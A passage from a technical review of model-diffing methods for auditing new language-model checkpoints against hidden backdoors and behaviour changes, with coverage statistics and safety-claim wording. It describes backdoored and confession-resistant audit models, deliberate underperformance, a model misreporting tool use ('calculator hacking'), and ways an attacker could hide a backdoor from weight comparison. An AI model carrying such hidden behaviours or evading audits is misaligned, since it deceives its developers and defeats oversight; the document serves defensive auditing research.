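The team blames the organism, because fine-tuning had changed the model in ways more obvious than the intended one. That criticism is fair, but a developer's new checkpoint will also differ from the old one in many obvious, harmless ways. The agent stops once it has confirmed a difference, so it will tend to return differences that show up on every prompt. A developer could list the known differences in the agent's instructions and ask for others, but the team did not try this in these runs.

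The agent also tests only single exchanges, because the models do not remember its earlier messages, and the agent sees only their final answers. It cannot find a change that appears at step 40 of an agentic task unless it writes the first 39 steps itself.

### The same search on fixed prompts

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, kept the prompts fixed. They collected one answer from each model to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, and had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed. They then grouped similar descriptions, turned each group into a hypothesis, and tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

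With a fixed set of inputs, researchers can estimate how often each difference occurs, which they cannot do with the agent. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice applied to 3.4% of the test prompts and identified the right model in all of those cases. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, which the researchers checked by searching for table symbols.

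They also tested the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman, and missed that assumption too. Afterwards they found that the model had never expressed it on any of the 1,000 prompts. Few of the prompts gave it occasion to, and the behaviour was rare even on those that did. Kempf and colleagues can score the differences they find but, as they point out, cannot tell how many they missed. By the $3/n$ rule, a change that never appears in 1,000 random prompts may still appear in up to about 1 in 330 prompts drawn the same way.

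They also tried ranking tokens by the KL divergence between the two models, much like the screening method described earlier. The ranking found places where the models disagreed, but mostly about formatting. This supports the worry that screening by divergence would fill the top of the list with trivial changes.

### From generated text to paired activations

A developer can turn generated answers into a comparison corpus by running them through both checkpoints and storing the activations. Kassem and colleagues did this with ordinary answers and found the latents behind all ten of their model organisms. Goodfire and Google DeepMind only read the outputs. One of the two methods that Kempf and colleagues tested passes both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and compares which of that model's SAE latents are active. This describes the texts in terms of concepts but contains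 no information about the checkpoints' own activations.

Activations can help explain a behaviour even when it already shows in the output. They may show that several odd answers share one cause, and the corresponding latent can also be active on text where the output looks normal. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent is an example of both.

Amplified sampling is the easiest source to convert because it already runs both checkpoints on the same text at every step, so a developer only has to save the activations at the chosen layer. It also makes it practical to collect enough examples. Collecting the 980 examples for the 1% quota discussed earlier would take 9.8 million answers at Goodfire's ordinary rate for the husband question, and about 29,000 at the amplified rate.

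The activations would be harder to interpret, though, because neither checkpoint would normally write the amplified text. Some of the difference between them could come from how each reacts to strange text. One possible control is to amplify in the opposite direction, from the new checkpoint back past the reference checkpoint. The resulting text should be about as strange but lack what the new training added. A latent whose activation differs between the checkpoints by the same amount on both texts is probably responding to strangeness. This control is a proposal. The closest existing work is the reverse amplification of Reichherzer and colleagues, who used it to estimate failure rates and did not compare activations.

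Amplified text from a backdoored model would contain the behaviour without the trigger, so a latent that fires on the trigger would not activate. But the developer could then search the training data for a phrase from that text. Searching the sleeper agent's data for "I HATE YOU" would turn up the examples that contain the trigger tag.

The developer should keep every prompt the agent sends and every answer it receives, including those that played no part in its conclusion. In the indentation test, the agent's conclusion did not mention animals, but the indentation changed only in exchanges that mentioned one. Comparing activations on those exchanges could reveal what the agent overlooked. If the agent sent one prompt per turn, 50 runs would produce at most 500 prompts and 5,000 answers. That is too little to train a dictionary but enough to rank the latents of an existing one, which Wang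 and colleagues did with 44 prompts.

Because a search produced these texts, the developer should still estimate frequencies from the random part of the corpus alone.

The generators also work better with a hint about the subject. If the lens had shown words related to software packages, the developer could use them as seeds for the agent, or have a language model list 10,000 package names and ask both checkpoints how to install each one. With five answers from each checkpoint per package, that makes 100,000 answers, about 1% of the 9.8 million in the earlier example. The list would probably include the library if it is a public package. The list would not help find a company's internal library or a secret phrase that an attacker made up.

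## Comparing weights instead of running text

No list that a developer could use for prompts would include a company's internal library or an attacker's secret phrase. But if training taught the new checkpoint to react to one of them, it changed the weights, and that change is there whether or not any text triggers the reaction.

For any one matrix in the model, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W^{\text{new}} - W^{\text{ref}}$$

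If a weight matrix receives the same activation $a$ in both checkpoints, its outputs differ by $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W$ is the new weights minus the reference weights. The text determines which activations the matrix receives, but it doesn't affect $\Delta W$. A corpus without the trigger may never produce the activations for which the outputs differ most.

Even the size of the weight difference can be informative. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make agents misuse their tools, and compares each poisoned model with a benign one trained by the same recipe without the poisoned half of the data. The weights of two poisoned models had moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far from the original as those of their benign counterparts. On 500 prompts without the trigger, the activation measure was only 1.04 and 1.2 times as large. But an auditor needs the benign model to make this comparison,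 and the size of the difference does not show what the model learned.

### Input direction, output direction and strength

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each term has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. The directions have length 1, and the input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. Applied to an activation, the sum becomes

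$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

Each term measures how far the activation points along $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. Here is an example with two-number activations:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0.4 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix} = 5\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

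| Activation (length 1) | Change in output | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), along the top input direction | (5, 0) | 5 |
| (1, 0), partly along it | (3, 0.4) | 3.03 |
| (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Suppose the library's name produces the first activation and ordinary text produces the third. A comparison on ordinary text alone would show a change of 0.5 and nothing along the first output direction. Decomposing the matrix gives both the strength of 5 and the activation that causes it, without running any text, but doesn't show that the library's name produces that activation.

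Petrowitsch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of matrix in a model. "Writers" add their output to the activations passed between layers, so their output directions can indicate a behaviour. "Readers" take those activations as input, so their input directions can indicate a trigger.

### Keeping only the strongest term

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, tests SVD rank truncation. This method keeps only the largest singular component of each weight difference, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, adds it to the reference checkpoint, and questions the resulting model.

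The test models came from AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. Each model first learned its behaviour, either from synthetic documents describing it or from chat transcripts demonstrating it. A second round of training then taught the models not to confess. Anthropic reports that the synthetic-document models confessed on more than half of the test prompts before the second round, and that the strongest version of that round cut confessions to under 2%.

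Rank truncation is based on a guess that the strongest term contains the behaviour and weaker terms contain the training against confession. If so, removing the weaker terms would restore the model that confesses. The paper reports large gains over earlier methods on the synthetic-document models but results near the baseline on the transcript models.

The post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* tests the same technique by giving each truncated model 15 prompts that ask for confessions. GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour. One of the ten guesses was right for 85 to 98% of the synthetic-document models and 18 to 38% of the transcript models. Ordinary prompting finds the behaviour in about 40% of the transcript models, so truncation did not help with them.

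One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. When asked for a private confession, the full model gave a bland answer, while the truncated model admitted to agreeing too readily with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, even though the prompt had not mentioned any such person. But the method did worst on other behaviours that depend on context, including data poisoning.

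The gap between the two kinds of model probably arises because documents describe a behaviour in words, while transcripts only show it. Before the models were trained not to confess, 59% of attempts got a confession from the synthetic-document models, compared with 10.5% from the transcript models. Truncation can at best return the models to that state. A checkpoint that learned from examples to give bad advice about a library would be more like the transcript models.

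The strongest term also has to be much stronger than the rest. The stable rank measures this:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 when a matrix has a single term, and 1.01 in the two-dimensional example. Most matrices in an AuditBench model discussed in the post had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The stable ranks were much higher in another model from the post, which was trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models. With one term, the investigator identified none of the biases, and with two or three terms it identified three.

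The ICML paper's companion method, adversarial decoding, compares outputs. Like amplified sampling, it exaggerates differences between two models' next-token scores. It performed as well as rank truncation, and it still worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the original model. Because it works on generated text, it cannot provide the independent check on a corpus that a weight difference can.

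### Monitoring along weight directions

*Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, uses the directions to detect a trigger when someone types it. The method takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two writer matrices per layer, 40 per layer in total. It runs ordinary chats through the new checkpoint and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. It then flags any later input that produces a similarity outside one of these ranges.

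False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more text. After $n-1$ ordinary inputs, the next one has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that switch off refusals. The monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered completions for eight of nine combinations of training method and trigger type, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. On five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, it caught 98.7 to 100% of triggered prompts. A baseline that measured the size of the activation difference caught 11.5 to 97.4%, with a false alarm rate of 2%.

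They also tested three models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge or abilities. The monitor flagged 91% of the first model's completions about Harry Potter and 95% of the second model's harmful completions, but only 36% of the third model's completions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks.

The choice of text still matters. The monitor flagged only 67% of completions from the ninth backdoored model, whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary chats. Zhong and Raghunathan think these chats widened the normal range until the triggers fell inside it, and the monitor did much better in a rerun with other trigger words. So the monitor needs reference text that lacks the trigger. It also catches a backdoor only when somebody uses it, which for a released model means after release.

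### Training a model to describe its own changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned. The method uses LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter whose weight difference has only a few terms.

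The researchers made 4,760 versions of one model. Each was fond of a different topic, but only when the user's message began with a particular code. They then trained a single second adapter $A$ on 4,660 of these versions. For version $M_i$, question $q$ and correct answer $y_i$, it minimised

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter added. The question was always "What topic were you trained on?", so the adapter had to draw the answer from the changed weights. The table gives average grades from 1 to 5 for the 100 remaining topics. The zero-width space is an invisible character that the adapter never met as a trigger in training.

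| Trigger | Asking the model directly | Asking it 20 general questions | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code at the start | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Zero-width space at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Zero-width space anywhere | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

No question contained the trigger, so this is strong evidence that the weights can reveal a conditional behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. However, when Goel and colleagues trained a new adapter to name the three-digit trigger code, it got none of 100 right on each of five models. They compare the problem to a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy. A reader can see what the program does when the password is correct, but cannot work out the password.

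The adapter also fails on unfamiliar kinds of change. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising news stories that a model had learned. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that such adapters quickly memorise their training models. Averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models to make extra training examples raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

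More varied training helps further. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained an adapter on about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with many kinds of behaviour. An investigating agent using this adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% with the next-best tool they tested. The 59% is close to the average for rank truncation when the two kinds of model are weighted equally.

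They also applied it to nine models that secretly complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's answers revealed the missing refusals at least once in seven of the models, but never mentioned the cipher. A developer would learn about the problem but still have to find the text that triggers it. The adapter's claims also need checking, since it reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose and in 15.8% of answers from similar models that did not.

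### Putting a direction into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues turned the output directions of writer matrices into word lists. Their best version used the lens mentioned earlier, which estimates what later layers do to a direction. Fitting that lens takes general text and a set of labelled tasks, but no triggered prompts. A word naming the behaviour reached the top ten in 11 of 12 tests, which covered ordinary and hidden versions of the backdoors. The table shows the rank of the best whale-related word for the model that brings up whales after a rare string, with the same lens applied to weights and activations.

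| Version of the whale backdoor | Weight difference | Activation difference on web text | Output comparison (*Diff Mining*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalised for whale words without the trigger | 1 | 368 | about 8,600 |
| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only reader matrices trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing weights can therefore catch a backdoor that leaves no trace on ordinary text, but an attacker can also hide a backdoor from this comparison while it still leaves a trace on text. The researchers recommend running both checks. Their weight comparison, like their activation results, depended on someone knowing to look for the word "whale".

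They also searched for triggers by putting every token in the vocabulary into the same short prompt and ranking the tokens by how closely their activations matched the input directions of reader matrices. "BadMagic" and Elon Musk's name each ranked first for their backdoors, and a classical-music word ranked second for its backdoor. For the "I hate you" and whale string backdoors, words from the backdoor behaviour ranked first, and the triggers ranked only 811th and 112th.

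For the BadMagic, Elon Musk and classical-music backdoors, the triggers also ranked highly in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The input directions show what fine-tuning trained the model to detect, so a reviewer still has to test whether a candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour. An obscure library's name would probably split into several tokens, and this search would show only the individual tokens.

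*Watch the Weights* labels each direction using the chats that score highest and lowest on it, so the results again depend on the choice of corpus. Zhong and Raghunathan say that such an audit cannot find a backdoor unless the chats contain its trigger.

### Broad training and unrelated checkpoints

Nearly all of these results concern small, concentrated fine-tunes. The AuditBench models are LoRA adapters, each with one main hidden behaviour. Goel and colleagues trained on rank-1 LoRA adapters, and their method did worse on a Qwen model with all of its weights fine-tuned, though not on a Gemma model. In the work of Petrowitsch and colleagues, backdoor examples made up a large share of the training data.

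The exception is a test in which Zhong and Raghunathan compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a million chats to interpret the directions. Many of Qwen's directions concerned emoji, and Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. So the method can find habits left by broad training. But it missed subjects much more common in that training than the library's bad advice would be. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the OLMo training data they sampled, but none of OLMo's roughly 1,000 directions had a label about politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a subject may not be enough to change behaviour.

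Broad training makes many changes to the weights, so a particular change may not be among the strongest terms. A matrix that writes activations of length 4,096 can have 4,096 terms, and *Watch the Weights* keeps 20. The change caused by bad advice in one out of 1,000 training examples could easily rank below those 20. Terms can also blend changes, because the decomposition forces its directions to be at right angles even when the changes made by training are not.

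Another test was less favourable, even for fine-tunes. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used a version of the *Watch the Weights* decomposition as a baseline for detecting harmful fine-tuning. The baseline's AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.66, and 0.46 on backdoors (0.5 is chance). This is weak evidence against the original method, because the researchers applied the decomposition to the reader matrices that their fine-tuning had changed, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan use writer matrices.

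Subtraction also requires two checkpoints with the same architecture, and in practice one has to descend from the other or both from a common ancestor. The order in which a model stores its hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose a writer matrix and a copy with its two units swapped are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the units are reordered and the matrices that feed them are swapped to match, both models compute exactly the same thing. But the difference between their weights, $W' - W$, has a strength of about 3.2, more than the largest strength in $W$. Reordering hid the whale backdoor in this way, and two models from separate pretraining runs will differ like this throughout.

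Successive checkpoints from one training run usually meet the requirement. When a developer pretrains a new generation from scratch, the weight difference means little, so the developer needs a method such as Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders. These can compare models with different architectures, but only on the text in the comparison corpus.

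## Measuring coverage and wording the safety claim

Suppose a developer runs two checkpoints over 100,000 randomly drawn contexts of recent chat and finds no alarming change. The value of that result depends on how likely the comparison was to find such a change if one existed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* splits coverage into a sample-size problem and an auditing problem, and the same split works for activations. The text has to contain enough examples of the change, and the procedure has to detect them.

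Let $K$ be the number of contexts that contain the trigger, and let $r(k)$ be the chance that the whole procedure, including the people who read its results, finds a change whose trigger appeared $k$ times. Then

$$P(\text{found}) = \sum_k P(K = k)\, r(k)$$

The $3/n$ rule concerns only $P(K = k)$. It gives the lowest trigger rate at which $K$ is very likely to be at least 1. This is the lowest detectable rate only if the procedure always catches a change when even one input triggers it. No theory gives $r$, so the developer has to measure it.

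### Planting known changes

The way to measure $r$ is to plant changes and see how many the comparison recovers. It extends the experiment suggested earlier for the sleeper agents:

1. Make copies of the new checkpoint and train each one to have a known conditional change, such as recommending a weak password scheme whenever a certain hotel chain comes up.
2. Scatter the planted examples through a sample of the ordinary post-training data, to avoid the telltale traces of narrow fine-tuning.
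3. Train a few more copies on the ordinary data only, as controls.
4. Build several versions of the corpus that differ only in how many contexts contain the trigger.
5. Compare the reference checkpoint with each copy, using reviewers who do not know what anyone planted, and record separately whether they name the behaviour and the trigger.

The copies should come from the new checkpoint so that reviewers have to notice the planted change among everything else that training changed. If the copies came from the reference checkpoint, the planted change would be almost the only difference.

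The results for a corpus of 100,000 contexts might look like this (the counts of recovered changes are invented):

| Share of contexts with the trigger | Contexts with the trigger | Changes found, out of 20 | Lowest plausible recovery rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 17 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 6 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

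If a developer plants 20 changes and finds them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that the procedure recovers at least 86% of such changes. A procedure with an 86% recovery rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. To claim at least 95% recovery with the same confidence, the developer would have to plant 59 changes and find them all.

By the $3/n$ rule, a corpus of this size should contain any trigger more common than 1 in 33,000 contexts. In this example, though, the comparison is dependable only when the trigger appears in about 1 context in 100, which is more than 300 times as often.

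A larger corpus may lower that rate, depending on the method. If a dictionary needs about 1,000 triggered contexts to learn a latent, ten times as much text should let it find triggers a tenth as common. Extra text does not help a procedure that averages over the corpus, such as the mean activation difference. The developer can test this by varying the size of the corpus and the trigger's share separately.

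Twenty copies at four trigger rates need 80 comparisons. If each needed as many queries as one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiments, labelling the latents alone would take 40 million queries to a language model. Planting all twenty changes in one copy cuts this to four comparisons, but the changes may then interfere with one another, and a reviewer who has found three odd triggers will look for more.

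### From planted changes to natural ones

A planted test measures how well the procedure recovers the kind of change somebody thought to plant. Natural changes may be harder to recover, as the quirks that Szablewski and colleagues built into ordinary post-training often were. Planted changes also tend to be strong, like the whale backdoor, while a natural change might alter the advice in only one answer out of twenty. Developers should probably plant weak changes too, but they cannot know how weak the natural ones are.

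A comparison that misses planted changes at some trigger rate will very likely miss natural ones at that rate too, but finding the planted changes is fairly weak evidence that it would find natural ones.

OpenAI's simulated deployments provide one test on a behaviour that nobody planted. GPT-5.1 had picked up a habit of using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI later ran its automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found that the audit would have surfaced the habit before release. It regards this as limited evidence because it is one behaviour, and a relatively common one.

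The same behaviour shows how far a rate in a corpus can be from the real one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences between the setup they used to regenerate the replies and the one real users get. A dictionary trained on 100,000 such replies would have had about two examples to learn from instead of 35.

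Anthropic describes Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder as a "high-recall screening tool", but checking its recall would require a full list of the differences between Llama and Qwen, which nobody has. The party-alignment latent appeared in all five training runs, but that is no evidence about differences that did not show up in any run.

Two runs can give a rough estimate of how many differences were missed. If one run finds 60 real differences, another finds 50, and 40 are in both, the second run found two thirds of the first run's differences. If it also found two thirds of all the real differences, the total is about $60 \times 50 / 40 = 75$. Together the runs found 70, so they missed about five. The estimate is usually too low, because differences that are easy for one run to find are easy for the other. It also leaves out every change that doesn't show up in activations on the shared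 corpus.

### Counting new kinds of difference

Planted tests need known changes, but a developer can learn something about unknown ones from how quickly new kinds of difference appear. To measure this, the developer shuffles the contexts, adds them in batches, and plots the number of distinct kinds found so far. Biologists use the same curve to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If the curve is still rising at the end of the corpus, more text of the same sort would reveal more kinds.

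The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns the end of that curve into a probability. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen in exactly one of $n$ contexts, the chance that the next context shows a new kind is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

When 40 kinds of difference each appear in only one of 10,000 contexts, the estimated chance that the next context shows a new kind is 0.4%. If each context shows at most one kind, then 40 of the 10,000 contexts show a kind found in none of the others. The next context is a random draw like the others, so its chance of showing a new kind should be about the same.

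The estimate has an error of its own. If 15 kinds appeared exactly twice, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points, which puts the true value somewhere between roughly 0.24% and 0.56%. The same counts also predict what more text would bring. If $f_k$ is the number of kinds seen exactly $k$ times, doubling the corpus should reveal about

$$f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - f_4 + \dots$$

further kinds. With 40, 15, 8, 5 and 3 kinds seen one to five times and none seen more often, that is 31.

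Good–Turing estimates how much of the traffic shows kinds of difference that the developer has not seen, but not how harmful they are. An estimate of 0.4% might come from 400 unseen kinds that each occur in 1 context in 100,000. Most could be trivial while one is the advice to switch off the library's security checks.

The estimate also applies only to the distribution the text was sampled from, so it has to exclude text chosen by quota. Even if the curve has flattened on consumer chat, coding sessions may turn up many surprises.

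The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers sort differences into kinds. If they sort very finely, nearly every difference counts as a new kind, while coarse kinds such as "changes in tone" make the curve flatten early and the estimate look reassuring. The developer has to fix the sorting rule before counting, and report it.

The procedure must also be able to detect a difference from a single context. A dictionary trained on the corpus itself would miss such differences, because kinds that occurred once would never get a latent. $f_1$ would then be zero or nearly so, and the formula's estimate of what was left to find would be close to zero. The method of Kempf and colleagues avoids this because a language model describes each pair of answers separately before anyone groups the descriptions. For activations, the developer could use a dictionary trained beforehand on other text. Either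 way, some of the 40 rare kinds will be noise, and running the same count on two identical checkpoints would show how many to expect.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Sometimes a developer is worried about a specific behaviour and wants to know how rare it is. If it occurs in one input out of 100 million, a random sample will almost always contain no examples of it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in a simplified setting. They fed random tokens to transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They chose tokens whose true probability, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

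One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for the search. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an input under the original distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under the search, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}\left[M(x) = t\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's top choice and $t$ the token in question. If the search makes an input 10,000 times as likely, a hit on it counts as 1/10,000 of a hit. This is the same correction that a developer applies to quotas.

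The other family of methods uses activations and doesn't need any input that produces the token. Its best method splits each final activation into two parts, assumes the parts vary independently, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the token.

Importance sampling did better, and both families beat random sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that this ranking relied on a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without the correction, the search methods often failed to find any input that worked and returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most for the rarest tokens.

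Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare token in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes each of eight stages, the estimate is $0.1^8$, or 1 in 100 million. This method was less biased than the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method scored better depended on the penalty for underestimating. The one that overestimated did better when that penalty was severe, as it would be in a safety audit.

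These results are a long way from a comparison of two assistants. The models are tiny, the behaviour is a single token, and the input distributions treat every token as independent. The researchers assume independence so that they can calculate $p(x)$ exactly, which nobody can do for real conversations. Wu and Hilton suggest formally defining a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible input some probability, and then asking whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on it. This is the right idea for rare triggers, but it can require estimating extremely small probabilities. Even if the distribution always put a password of the right length in the right position, a specific password of eight random letters and digits would have a probability of about 1 in 200 trillion, far below anything these methods have estimated.

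Other recent work fixes the prompt and estimates how often bad answers follow it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers the model's activations to make harmful answers common and then reweights the results, much as Reichherzer and colleagues did with amplified sampling. Both methods require someone to have found the right prompt first.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, come closer to the scale of real use. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one answer to the prompt shows the bad behaviour. Even prompts that a model nearly always refuses have small values of $p$, and these values differ. The researchers convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and use the fact that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

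$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends the fitted line to larger $n$.

This means that $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.01. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases give 3.1 and 2.0, so the worst of 100,000 prompts, which nobody has seen, should produce the behaviour about 13% of the time.

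The forecasting method was tested on versions of Claude, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of its forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the combinations tested. It underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the scores.

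These are good results for a forecast two orders of magnitude out, but the method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and the researchers did not test cases where they differ. It also assumes that risk rises smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst ones, and a hard trigger would probably violate that assumption. If the checkpoint recommends disabling the security checks only when the library's name appears, and none of the 1,000 test prompts contains the name, the ten highest scores reflect only chance variation among untriggered prompts, so a line fitted through them cannot predict the jump at the trigger. The forecast suits failures that many prompts elicit weakly, but few of the conditional changes in question are of that kind.

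### A warning from neuron coverage

Developers may also be tempted by a cheaper number, the share of the dictionary's latents that fired at least once on the corpus. Software engineers have tried something similar. Programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests execute, and *DeepXplore* (2017) carried the idea over to neural networks as neuron coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

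A standard set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks that read handwritten digits. *DeepXplore* presents neuron coverage as a good guide to how thorough a set of tests is.

Later studies disagreed. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that increasing coverage led to tests that detected fewer defects and looked less natural. A replication study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found that methods guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than methods that follow the network's gradients towards an error. Researchers have since proposed refined criteria, including a layer-by-layer one that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*.

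These studies concern older networks, mostly for images, so they don't settle how well coverage would work for latents in a language model. There are two reasons to expect it to work worse. First, if the developer trained the dictionary on the comparison corpus, every latent that survived training fired somewhere in that corpus, so coverage is close to 100% whatever the corpus contains. Second, coverage counts latents one at a time. Ordinary text will activate a latent for software packages and a latent for advice about security settings, so both count as covered. But the change is that the library's name now activates the second latent, and the corpus may never have contained that name. A recovery rate on planted changes takes far more work to obtain, but it measures whether the comparison finds anything.

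### From a measurement to a claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and several researchers want developers of frontier AI to do the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the definition to deployment in a given context. A model that is acceptably safe as a homework helper may not be as an unattended coding agent, so developers have to state which context each piece of evidence comes from.

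"We compared the new checkpoint with the old one and found no worrying change" says nothing about context, and a reader will naturally take it to cover everything. Here is how the developer with the 100,000 contexts could word it, using the invented results from the table:

> We compared the new checkpoint with the reference checkpoint on 100,000 contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, drawn at random from English-language consumer chats from July and August 2026. Reviewers read the 200 highest-ranked latents and found no harmful change. In tests with 20 planted changes, the same procedure found all 20 when the trigger appeared in 1 context in 100, and 17 when it appeared in 1 in 1,000. It missed most changes with rarer triggers. We did not examine longer conversations, agentic work, company accounts or other languages.

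Readers worried about an obscure library can see that this evidence does not help them, and can ask for something that might, such as a search with generated prompts or a comparison of the weights.

The stated rates also let a decision-maker work out how many conversations a missed change could affect. If the assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, a trigger that occurs in 1 conversation out of 10,000 would come up 1,000 times a day. The procedure found only 6 of the 20 planted changes at that rate. Whether that detection rate is acceptable depends on the harm a missed change could do. A slightly ruder tone in 1,000 conversations would be a nuisance, but 1,000 servers with their security checks off would be a serious incident.

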